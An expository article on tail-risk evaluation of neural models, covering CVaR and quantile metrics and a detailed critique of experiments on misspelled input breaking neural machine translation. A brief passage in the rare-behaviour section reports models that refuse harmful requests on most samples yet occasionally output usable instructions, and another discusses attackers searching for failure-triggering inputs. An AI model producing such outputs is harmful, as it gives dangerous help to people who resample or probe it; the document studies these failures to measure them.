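# Severe failures on rare inputs in neural models with high average accuracy

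## What a mean score measures and what the tail is

Neural models are programs that learn a task from examples. A training procedure adjusts a large number of values, called parameters, until most of the model's outputs on the examples are correct. Neural models translate text, sort images, answer questions and operate other software. Developers judge them mainly by their average score over a set of test cases. Many score very well, but even these can fail badly on a few inputs, many of them of kinds that were rare in the training data. Machine translation is useful for studying such failures because people misspell words in countless ways, and a translation system must produce some output for each one.

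Judging models by average performance is an old convention. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) states that classical statistical machine learning considers a model good if its average test loss is small, and guarantees nothing about its other qualities.

### The mean and its alternatives

The *input distribution*, written $D$, fixes how probable each kind of input is. The distribution behind the training data and the distribution of real use are seldom the same, so a claim about an average has to name the one it refers to. The *loss* is a number for how bad the model's output is in one case, with zero for a perfect output. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, keep this score for a single case apart from *risk*, their word for any figure that summarises the losses of a whole population. The simplest such figure is the mean loss:

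$$\text{mean loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer, $h(x)$ is the model's output and $\ell$ is the loss. The mean loss is the loss to expect on one case drawn at random from $D$. An evaluator estimates it by averaging the losses over a test set of $n$ cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, mean accuracy is one minus the mean loss.

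The mean is the right figure for many purposes. If each point of loss takes an editor one minute to fix, the total editing time per year is the mean loss times the number of documents, however the loss is distributed among them. The mean is inadequate when gains on some inputs cannot offset losses on others. For example, saving a few seconds on each of ten thousand requests does not make up for deleting a database on another.

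Suppose two systems each give 10,000 answers. System A loses 1 point on every answer. System B loses 0.9 points on 9,990 answers and 100 points on the other ten. B's mean loss is (9,990 × 0.9 + 10 × 100) / 10,000 = 0.9991, slightly better than A's mean loss of 1. A buyer who compares only means will pick B.

An obvious repair is to look further up the sorted list of losses. Writing $L$ for the loss of a random case, the *quantile* at level $\beta$ is

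$$Q(\beta) = \min\{t : P(L \le t) \ge \beta\}$$

so that at least a share $\beta$ of cases lose no more than $Q(\beta)$. The 95th percentile is $Q(0.95)$, and people in finance know the same quantity as value at risk. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that wants at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies to stay under a toxicity score of 0.05. A requirement like that puts no limit at all on the remaining 7.5%. For the two systems above, the quantile makes matters worse: the 95th percentile is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, and B's figure is still 0.9 at the 99.9th percentile. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, made this complaint about banking practice. Value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst cases, so it stays the same however large the other losses in that set become.

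Their alternative was to average the worst cases. The result goes by several names, of which *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the usual one in machine learning. In the notation of Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, with $\tau$ for the share of cases that count as worst,

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau Q(1-u)\,du$$

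On a test set of $n$ examples, CVaR is the average of the largest $\tau n$ losses, with $\tau n$ rounded up. At $\tau = 1$ it includes every loss, so it equals the mean. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the *worst case*, $\max L$, which is the largest loss that has any probability of occurring.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1 | 0.9991 |
| 95th percentile | 1 | 0.9 |
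| 99.9th percentile | 1 | 0.9 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 2.882 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |

CVaR must average exactly the stated share of the worst losses. Some papers instead define it as the mean of every loss at or above the quantile. That definition fails for System B, where the quantile is 0.9 and all 10,000 losses are at least 0.9, so the "tail" average is just the overall mean, 0.9991. Acerbi and Tasche traced the discrepancy to ties at the quantile, which are common when graders use a coarse scale.

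CVaR also depends on the share of answers chosen. The worst 5% of B's answers includes its ten disasters and 490 ordinary answers, so CVaR is under 3. Over the worst 0.1%, CVaR is 100, but it is then calculated from only ten answers, and catching even one such failure takes more tests the rarer it is. If the share is too wide, CVaR may add nothing to the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), a paper on language-model agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools), points out that CVaR moves exactly with the mean when every imperfect run fits inside the chosen share.

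Right-or-wrong scoring is an extreme case of this. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proved that for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, CVaR under such scoring is the error rate divided by $\tau$, capped at 1. Two such models with equal accuracy therefore have equal CVaR, however severe their mistakes are. Measuring severity requires a graded loss, because right-or-wrong scores don't record how bad each mistake is.

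Zhai and colleagues also show that choosing among classifiers at random can reduce the loss on the worst inputs without changing average accuracy. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no two make a mistake on the same input. If one is picked at random for each request, average accuracy is still 90%, but no input has more than a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer. The expected loss over the worst tenth of inputs is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single fixed classifier of the same accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents. Accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A user can learn not to give the first agent the tasks it always fails.

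*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) found almost the same order when ranking eleven language models by mean harm and by CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three other models graded the replies for harm. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro switch places, as A and B do. Claude had the lower mean (0.449 against 0.463) but the higher CVaR (3.782 against 3.499). Across all eleven models, the highest mean is about fourteen times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is about five times the lowest. Abhishek and colleagues also caution that some models with close CVaRs are statistically indistinguishable on that measure. Their abstract reports more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but the table of mean and CVaR does not support that.

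In other data, mean and tail rankings disagree more. According to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), Nitsure and colleagues found in 2024 that rankings by tail average differed from rankings by mean win rate on an instruction-following benchmark and on toxicity benchmarks. These results suggest that a mean separates a poor model from a good one well enough but is unreliable for choosing between two models whose means are close.

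### Rare inputs, large losses, rare outputs

Researchers use "the tail" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A *rare input* is an input of a kind that has low probability under the training distribution. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts rare content in web text into little-used languages and dialects, customs of places with a small online presence, specialist knowledge, and facts too recent or too old to appear often. Some of these are rare only in the training data. Amharic sentences, for example, are rare in a web corpus but ordinary for people who write in Amharic, so a model can have a high mean score and still have low accuracy for that whole group of users. Rare inputs don't always cause failures. A translation system that copies a web address unchanged has made no error, even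 if the address appears nowhere in its training data.

The *loss tail* is the small share of cases with the largest errors, whether or not their inputs are rare. *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022), a study of rare translation errors, gives an example from Google's English–German service in January 2021. The source was a line of pandemic news about reminding students to stay 6 feet apart, and the translation gave the distance as "6 Meter", over three times as far. The important words in the source are all common, and the phrase appeared often in English news that year.

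The *output tail* belongs to one fixed input. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the developer decides how to pick from them. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, greedy search, which always takes the most probable token, and beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and returns the best, both give the same output every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that now and then an improbable answer comes out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define for a query $x$ and a behaviour $B$ the elicitation probability

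$$p(x) = P(\text{a sampled output } o \text{ to } x \text{ shows } B)$$

and report that for many queries it is small but not zero, often under 0.01. That holds even for some requests which the model refuses on most draws and occasionally answers with usable instructions. In those cases the output tail and the loss tail coincide. They need not. Asked an everyday question, a model may once in a thousand draws choose an odd turn of phrase that is perfectly correct. Badhe and colleagues note that the right answer to an obscure question can itself lie among the improbable tokens, and that sampling methods which cut those tokens off for the sake of coherence cut off the right answer too.

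The "6 Meter" error can occur without an output tail, because a system with greedy search would repeat it every time it received that sentence.

### How often, and how bad

Multiplying the frequency of failures by their severity can give the same result for frequent minor failures and rare severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues record the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rule, and the average severity of violations in the other tasks, scored 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their combined safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and that average severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks therefore both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety separately, because an agent may behave safely 99% of the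 time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for agents to have mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones.

Frequency also depends on who chooses the inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes the probability of failure as

$$P_{x\sim D}\,(C(M(x)) = 1)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output and $C$ a detector that returns 1 when the output is catastrophic. This is a *failure rate*, and $D$ is its *reference distribution*. Change $D$ and the rate changes, though the model is the same. A string of characters that turns up once in a billion ordinary requests gives a negligible failure rate while $D$ describes ordinary users. Somebody who wants the failure and has a few weeks to look for it may find that string and send it a thousand times in an afternoon.

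The Alignment Research Center distinguishes users who accidentally enter inputs that nobody tried during training from users who search for bad inputs with more resources than the developer spent. It also suggests treating a team of testers as a distribution and asking how likely their way of working is to produce a failure. The useful figures for accidental failures are the failure rate and CVaR under real use, but for a determined attacker it is more useful to consider the worst case that the attacker's search could find. Misspellings are mostly accidental, although an attacker can produce them too.

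### Words, tokens and translation scores

Rare inputs are unavoidable in language because most words are rare. Almost every page contains some rare words, even though each of them hardly ever occurs. Under Zipf's law, which the linguist George Zipf popularised, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. Badhe and colleagues describe the facts in web text as following approximately the same pattern. If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the 100 most common words would make up 43% of running text and the 90,000 least common would make up 19%. The word at rank 50,000 would appear about once in 600,000 words.

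Researchers don't agree on why word counts fall off this way. Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that a rich-get-richer process can produce a distribution close to Zipf's. In this process, a writer mostly reuses words in proportion to how often they have already appeared, and occasionally introduces a new one. George Miller pointed out two years later that random typing also comes close. With 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely, each additional letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the probability of any one of them by 27, so rank grows about as fast as frequency falls. Miller's argument is a reason not to read too much psychology into the curve, but real words are not random strings, and his argument doesn't explain why a particular word is common.

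Translation systems once used a fixed list of whole words and could not represent anything outside it. Most now use *subword tokens*. The most common scheme, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text, merges it into a new unit, and repeats this until the list of units reaches a set size, often tens of thousands. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare word or a misspelling of a common one stays in several pieces. If a typist swaps two letters in the middle of "language", the model receives several fragments it has seldom seen in that order instead of one familiar token.

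The system that reads these tokens usually has two parts. The *encoder* turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, one list per token, each of which depends on the surrounding tokens as well. The *decoder* writes the translation one token at a time, and at each step computes probabilities for the next token from the encoder's numbers and from what it has written so far:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)$$

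To score the result, researchers have relied for two decades on BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. An evaluator counts how many of the single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences in the system's output also occur in a human reference translation, and divides by the number of sequences in the output to get four precisions, $p_1$ to $p_4$. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

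where $BP$, the brevity penalty, falls below 1 when the output as a whole is shorter than the reference. The counts for each precision come from the entire test set. BLEU is therefore a corpus score and not a mean of sentence scores. (Many decent translations of a single sentence share no four-word sequence with the reference, and the unsmoothed formula would give them zero.)

Because of this pooling, a ruined sentence barely changes the score. Suppose a test set has 3,000 sentences of equal length and a BLEU of 30. If three average translations are replaced with unrelated text of the same length, each of the four precisions falls by a thousandth of its value and BLEU drops to 29.97, which most papers would print as 30.0. BLEU also does not weight errors by severity. Writing "Meter" where the reference has "Fuß" loses the same few matches as a harmless synonym would. CVaR cannot be applied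 directly to BLEU, because BLEU has no separate losses to sort.

COMET, which Ricardo Rei and colleagues introduced in 2020, scores translations one sentence at a time. A neural model takes the source, the translation and usually a reference, and predicts the score a human judge would give. A system's score is the mean over sentences, and this is the number normally published. An evaluator who keeps the individual scores can examine the worst ones, to the extent that the scoring model is reliable on unusual inputs.

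Raunak and colleagues criticize both kinds of metric and support their criticism with an experiment. They trained English–German systems that differed only in how the training data had been cleaned. On the standard test set of a 2020 translation competition, the system with no cleaning had a higher BLEU score than the one with standard cleaning. They then translated a million more sentences and ran detectors for particular faults on the output. The system with standard cleaning left out content less often, produced fewer *hallucinations* (output, often fluent, whose content is detached from the source) and made fewer mistakes with numbers and currencies. A developer choosing by BLEU would have shipped the system that was worse for anyone who cares about those faults.

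Raunak and colleagues also ran the detectors on commercial services' translations of 100,000 sentences and flagged 318 by Google, 54 by Amazon and 25 by Microsoft. The services have changed since January 2021, and the counts are best read as minimums even for that date, because the detectors were designed to flag only errors that were nearly certain. Google's count is about 0.3% of the sentences. At that rate, a standard test set of a few thousand sentences would contain perhaps ten such errors, too few to change the rounded BLEU score.

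## Belinkov and Bisk's experiment with misspelled text in neural translation

In 2016, several researchers claimed that the newest translation systems could handle misspelled text. A system that reads single characters still receives most of the letters of a misspelled word, so it has some chance of recovering the word. *An Efficient Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2016) claimed that its system was the first neural one able to translate misspelled words. Lee, Cho and Hofmann (2016), in *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation*, described their system, char2char, as robust against a few spelling mistakes. Their example is a German question with "solltne" for "sollten" and "nich" for "nicht". char2char correctly translated it as "Why should we not be friends?", while a system with subword tokens gave "Why are we to be friends?"

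In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) misspelled the source text of whole test sets, about three thousand sentences. All three systems they tested, including char2char, lost most of their BLEU score. These results concern systems from 2017 and 2018, and later and larger models need separate tests.

### Three systems and one set of talks

The systems differ in how they turn letters into numbers. Each represents a character, a token or a word by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Two also use *convolutional filters*. A filter slides along the text, multiplies the embeddings of a few consecutive characters by learned weights and adds the results, so its output is large for particular letter patterns.

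char2char has no notion of a word at all. Its filters cover between one and eight characters, the strongest response of each filter in every stretch of five characters goes on to the rest of the encoder, and the decoder writes the translation letter by letter. Lee and colleagues trained the German version on 4.5 million sentence pairs and the Czech version on 12.1 million, all from the 2015 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. In both languages it scored higher than their subword systems on the competition's test sets. Its average performance was therefore good by the standards of the day.

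Nematus, a translation toolkit behind several top entries in such competitions, uses subword tokens from byte-pair encoding. Belinkov and Bisk used its best single models for German and Czech without further training, and did the same with char2char.

Belinkov and Bisk trained the third system, charCNN, themselves. It keeps words as units but computes each word's representation from its characters. A thousand filters, each six characters wide, pass over the word, and the representation includes each filter's largest response. The decoder outputs whole words from a list and uses an unknown-word marker for anything else.

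The test sentences come from TED talks, public lectures with translated transcripts. About 1,400 are in German, 1,000 in Czech and 800 in French, and all are translated into English. charCNN was also trained on TED talks, with 210,000 sentences for German, while the other two systems were trained on far more text of other kinds. Comparing the systems with each other therefore can't separate the effects of design from those of training data, so it is safer to compare one system's scores on clean and noisy text.

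### Four rules and three lists of human mistakes

*Synthetic noise* is text with errors that a rule put there. Belinkov and Bisk wrote four such rules.

| Noise | Rule | "noise" becomes | Words affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last in place | nosie | Four letters or more |
| Mid | Shuffle all letters except the first and last | nisoe | Four letters or more |
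| Rand | Shuffle all letters | iones | All |
| Key | Replace one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | noide | All |

The rules differ greatly in how many forms they can produce. For "noise", Swap allows two results, Mid allows six orders of the inner letters, and Rand allows 120 orders of the whole word. Key replaces only one letter, but the new letter does not belong to the word. None of the four rules changes a word's length.

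*Natural noise* consists of errors that people actually made. Nobody had a large body of misspelled talks with translations, so Belinkov and Bisk collected mistakes from elsewhere and made a look-up table for each language that matched correct words to their recorded misspellings. They then replaced every word in the talks that had an entry. If a word had several recorded misspellings, they drew one at random with equal probability.

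| Language | Origin of the errors | Words with an entry | Errors per word | Test tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Wikipedia edit histories | 65,156 | 2.7 | 41% |
| German | Wikipedia edits and learners' texts | 1,344 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Czech | Essays by non-native speakers | 6,036 | 2.6 | 51% |

The French errors are mostly wrong accents, homophones and verb endings. The Czech errors include confused voiced and voiceless consonants, missing sound changes and wrong inflections. The German table is tiny, but it covers as large a share of the text as the French one because a few very common words make up much of any text. The share falls to 25% among German words of more than four letters, so most of the German errors are in short, common words.

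The test sets use misspellings that people actually made, but not at the rates people make them. Every word with a recorded misspelling is misspelled at every occurrence, whereas a person who once wrote "erfaren" for "erfahren" does not write it every time. A rare misspelling of a word is also as likely to appear as a common one.

### Scores on noisy text

These are the BLEU scores for German. Nobody had added noise to the training data of any of the three systems.

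| System | Clean | Natural | Key | Swap | Mid | Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |

The results for Czech were much the same. Nematus's score fell from 29.65 on clean text to 1.41 with keyboard typos and 11.88 with natural noise. For French, Belinkov and Bisk tested only charCNN, which scored 42.54 on clean text, 8.26 with keyboard typos and 17.42 with natural noise.

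One wrong letter per word damaged Nematus's translations nearly as much as shuffling every letter. A likely reason is that Nematus splits words into subword tokens. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017), a similar study from some months earlier, gives an example of how scrambling changes these tokens. "Purchase" is normally split into "purcha" and "se", but the scrambled form "pchasure" is split into "p", "cha" and "sure", and the last piece is also the token for an ordinary English word. A character-level system receives the same letters in a slightly different order. In the German results, both character-level systems kept more of their score than Nematus did under every kind of noise.

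Belinkov and Bisk conclude that more noise means worse translation. That holds for Rand, but Nematus did worse on Swap than on Mid in both languages, although Mid disturbs the text more. This may be because Mid's random shuffle sometimes returns the letters to their original order. In a four-letter word, half the shuffles of the two inner letters would change nothing.

The charCNN scores of 14.02 on natural errors and 6.40 on keyboard typos don't show that natural errors are milder, because natural errors changed 40% of the German test tokens and keyboard typos changed nearly all of them. A fairer comparison holds the share of changed words constant. Belinkov and Bisk plot the German scores of Nematus and char2char against that share for natural errors, swaps and full shuffles, and report substantial drops even at small amounts of noise.

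How much of the drop would follow from BLEU alone? Suppose that each misspelled word spoils its own translation and nothing else, and that misspellings fall at random on 40% of words. A matching sequence of $n$ words then survives with probability $0.6^n$. With the length of the output unchanged,

$$\text{BLEU}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{BLEU}_{\text{clean}} \cdot (0.6 \cdot 0.6^2 \cdot 0.6^3 \cdot 0.6^4)^{1/4} \approx 0.28 \cdot \text{BLEU}_{\text{clean}}$$

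This gives about 9.5 for Nematus, which scored 10.68; 9.7 for charCNN, which scored 14.02; and 8.4 for char2char, which scored 12.68. The measured scores are all higher, probably because the systems translated some of the misspelled words correctly. The calculation is crude, since words do not correspond one to one between languages. Still, it shows that errors in 40% of the words are enough to lower a score from 34 to 11, even if the rest of each sentence is translated as well as before.

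Heigold and colleagues tested lighter noise. Their German–English system with subword tokens scored 31.6 on clean news text, 19.8 when each letter position had a 5% chance of a swap, 16.1 when 5% of characters were replaced at random, and 3.6 when every word's inner letters were scrambled. A system with a character-level encoder held up better, scoring 30.7 on clean text and 25.0, 21.7 and 5.4 under the same three kinds of noise. If words average six letters, replacing 5% of characters alters roughly a quarter of the words. Both systems therefore lost a good part of their score at noise levels well below those in Belinkov and Bisk's tables.

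### The scrambled "Cambridge" sentence

A well-known text that circulated online in the early 2000s was written in scrambled words and contained the claim that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version to a native speaker who had never seen it, and the speaker translated it without difficulty.

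None of the machine translation systems translated the scrambled German correctly. char2char produced a fluent but unrelated sentence, "Cambridge Universtätte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtätten", then repeated most of those words. This resembles what *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) calls a detached hallucination. Nematus mostly copied the scrambled German into its English output, with an occasional invention such as "splashed it kenie Rlloe". charCNN translated "Cambridge University" correctly but put its unknown-word marker where "study" belongs, then produced "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". Google Translate's output on 2 February 2018 included "the boulders in a Wrot that is integral to Sahce".

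Anyone can see that the Nematus output is broken, but a reader who doesn't know German might mistake char2char's odd sentence for a clumsy translation of a real statement about Cambridge. Both outputs have BLEU scores near zero, so the metric doesn't reflect this difference.

The contrast with human readers is real but weaker than the example suggests. According to Rayner, White and Liversedge (2008), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, the text was a hoax and nobody at Cambridge had done such research. Matt Davis, a language researcher at Cambridge, found some truth in its individual claims but judged it false as a whole. In experiments that Belinkov and Bisk cite, readers were 11% slower in noisier conditions. Belinkov and Bisk also write that humans can decipher random letter orders without training, but their own evidence is one speaker and one sentence that keeps first and last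 letters in place. They did not ask anyone to translate talks in which every word was fully scrambled, and working out that "iones" is "noise" is closer to solving an anagram than to reading.

### Spell checking

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether running a spell checker before translation would help. They translated the clean and the naturally misspelled talks with Google Translate, then passed the misspelled version through Google's spell checkers, accepted the first suggestion for every flagged mistake, and translated the corrected text.

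| Language | Clean | Natural noise | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered about a third of the lost translation quality in German and less than a fifth in French, but it lowered quality further in Czech. French and German misspellings often had a single suggested correction, whereas the Czech checker tended to list many possible forms of the word, and the first was often wrong. A wrong correction also replaces a visibly misspelled word with a valid word that has a different form or meaning, which leaves no sign of the error for later steps to detect.

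Part of the remaining gap comes from errors that a word-by-word spell checker cannot flag. A French writer who picks the wrong homophone or verb ending has usually still written a real word. A person who reviewed the suggestions in context would do better than the automatic procedure did, so the scores underestimate what correction could achieve.

### Averaging the letters

The failures with scrambled words suggested an obvious repair: build a system that ignores letter order. Belinkov and Bisk call theirs meanChar. It represents a word of $n$ letters by the average of its character embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

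$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so "noise", "nosie", "nisoe" and "iones" all get the same $w$. The rest of the system resembles charCNN. Trained only on clean text, meanChar scores 27.53 on both clean and scrambled German, while charCNN's score falls from 34.79 to 1.02 on fully shuffled words.

The repair lowers translation quality on ordinary text by about 7 points in German and 8 in French. The German words "nie" (never) and "ein" (a) contain the same three letters, so meanChar can distinguish them only by context. In Czech the method failed outright, scoring 3.73 on clean text against 25.99 for charCNN. Belinkov and Bisk suspect that the language's richer system of word endings is the cause.

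Averaging also doesn't help with mistakes that change which letters a word contains. In German, meanChar scored 3.34 on keyboard typos and 9.41 on natural noise, both below charCNN. Belinkov and Bisk then trained meanChar on noisy text as well, with erratic results. MeanChar receives the same input for scrambled text as for clean text, so training on a mix of Rand and Key should be no harder than training on Key alone. Yet adding Rand raised the German score on keyboard typos from 8.84 to 22.41 and lowered the French score from 29.75 to 11.09. Some of these training runs probably went wrong for reasons unrelated to spelling, so the differences between them deserve little weight.

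### Training on misspelled text

The second repair changed charCNN's training data but not its design. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the training set with a misspelled copy that had the same number of sentences and words, and left the English text unchanged. For mixtures, they chose one kind of noise at random for each sentence. The German scores illustrate the results, and the last column is the unweighted average of the six test scores.

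| Training text | Clean | Natural | Key | Swap | Mid | Rand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 | 12.31 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 13.37 | 4.78 | 34.76 | 29.03 | 2.19 | 19.47 |
| Rand | 33.65 | 14.47 | 3.00 | 33.44 | 33.75 | 33.56 | 25.31 |
| Key | 32.87 | 13.88 | 33.28 | 10.13 | 8.39 | 1.16 | 16.62 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 34.59 | 4.80 | 8.20 | 5.73 | 0.93 | 13.34 |
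| Rand + Key | 32.03 | 15.59 | 31.23 | 31.57 | 31.32 | 31.58 | 28.89 |
| Rand + Key + Natural | 31.29 | 31.60 | 29.81 | 30.93 | 30.54 | 30.04 | 30.70 |

Training on one kind of noise almost eliminated the drop in translation quality on that kind. Among the types of scrambling, training on a harder type also helped with easier ones. After training on full shuffles, charCNN could translate text with swaps, but after training on swaps it could not translate full shuffles.

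Training on one family of errors barely helped with others. Training on shuffled words even lowered the score on keyboard typos, from 6.40 to 3.00. No purely synthetic training set changed the German score on natural noise by more than two points. Heigold and colleagues had similarly concluded that a mismatch between training and test in the type of error can matter more than a mismatch in the amount. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) qualifies the finding for natural noise, reporting that a different blend of synthetic errors recovered 20% to 50% of the lost BLEU.

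The mix of three had the best average in all three languages, though it was never the best on any single kind of noise. In French it averaged 35.70, against 35.51 for the mix of Rand and Key, but on natural errors it scored 31.77 and the other mix only 18.71. The averages are close because they count six test sets equally, and four of those contain errors made by a program. For translating what people actually type, the mix of three is much better.

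Noise training also lowered scores on clean text. Training on the mix of three kinds of noise lowered them by 3.5 points in German and 5.6 in French, possibly because the mix included no clean sentences. Heigold and colleagues kept half of their training sentences clean, and their character-level system's score on clean text fell only from 30.7 to 30.6 after noise training.

charCNN trained on natural noise did better on misspelled German (34.59) than on correct German (25.79). This happened because the look-up procedure replaced every occurrence of the 1,344 German words that had an entry, so their correct spellings almost disappeared from the training text. As a result, even common words were unfamiliar to the model when spelled correctly.

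The high score of 34.59 on natural noise may reflect little more than familiarity with a fixed list, because the misspellings in the training and test sets come from the same table. The German table has about 3,400 misspellings, and Belinkov and Bisk replaced 37% of some four million training words with them, so each appeared more than 400 times on average. They acknowledge the overlap and checked that it did not reduce the share of test words absent from the training set, but this leaves open whether charCNN could translate a human misspelling that was not in the table. The result for Rand is better evidence of a general skill, because the letters of an eight-letter word with no repeats can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and most of the orders in the test set cannot have occurred in training.

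The system trained on the mix of three also translated the scrambled Cambridge sentence, and Belinkov and Bisk call the result reasonable. It is much better than the earlier attempts, but it says "it doesn't matter which technology in a word", with "technology" where the German has the word for "order", so the translation is readable but loses the point of the original.

### Inside the filters, and inside the mistakes

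The filters in charCNN respond to letter patterns, but the model can still learn to translate words whose letters are in random order. If a filter learns to give all six positions in its window the same weight, it adds up the letters regardless of their order. Belinkov and Bisk guessed that some filters in the mixed system had learned to do this while others still responded to patterns.

To check, they measured how much each filter's weights vary across its six positions. Each character embedding has 25 dimensions. For dimension $d$, with $w_{f,k,d}$ as the weight of filter $f$ at position $k$, they computed

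$$v_d = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{f=1}^{1000} \text{Var}_{k}(w_{f,k,d})$$

which gives 25 numbers per system. After training on Rand all 25 were small and close together, as they should be if nearly every filter adds up letters, and charCNN had in effect taught itself something like meanChar. After training on Key or on natural noise they were large and spread out. The mixed system fell in between.

This supports the account of Rand well, but it supports the division of labour among filters less well, because $v_d$ is an average over all 1,000 filters. The average would be middling if half the filters had uniform weights and half had varied ones, but also if every filter had moderately varied weights. The distribution of variances across individual filters would distinguish these two cases.

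To understand the poor transfer to natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 German mistakes by hand. Phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" or "Tud" for "Tut", made up 34%. Omitted letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren", made up 32%. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters ("Eltren" for "Eltern"), insertions and combinations of errors.

With 40 examples, a share of 34% could easily be 20% or 50% in the whole collection, so the sample doesn't show which of the two classes is more common. It is more reliable evidence that the four rules miss many natural errors. About two thirds of the sample belongs to classes the rules were not designed to imitate, and no rule that keeps a word's length can produce an omission. Some natural errors are also valid words, such as "zieht" ("pulls") for "sieht" ("sees"). A translation system has to use the rest of the sentence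 to detect such an error, and training on scrambled letters gives it no practice in doing so.

### From misspelled test sets to rare inputs

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, cite the experiment to support the view that such models are likely to fail on the tail end of the data distribution, for example on noisy text. This reading assumes that words misspelled in these ways had low probability under each system's training distribution, and that this low probability, rather than a loss of information in the text, caused the errors. Belinkov and Bisk did not test these assumptions directly.

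The claim about probability is plausible, because TED talk transcripts are edited and any particular misspelling of a given word is rare even in messier text. But Belinkov and Bisk did not count misspellings in the training data of char2char or Nematus. Errors like "zieht" also don't fit the description well, because the word is common and only its place in the sentence is unusual.

Belinkov and Bisk's noise training offers good evidence that the failures came from gaps in the training data. Changing only the training text raised charCNN's score on the same German sentences with keyboard typos from 6.40 to 33.28, within two points of the score on clean text. The misspelled words must therefore have contained nearly all the information needed for translation. (Noise can destroy information, as when Heigold and colleagues' letter swaps turned a price of $10.74 into $1.074, which no reader could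 correct.) The drop in score on correctly spelled German after natural-noise training supports the same explanation, since that kind of text was missing from the training data.

This establishes a difference between kinds of input that were nearly absent from training and kinds that filled it. Rare inputs lie in between. The lowest share for any error type in either study is 10%, the proportion of Heigold and colleagues' training sentences that had scrambled words. Training on this data raised their character-level system's score on scrambled text from 5.4 to 20.0, though the swaps in other sentences contributed to the gain. Neither study reports translation scores for an error type that occurred in, say, one training sentence in a thousand.

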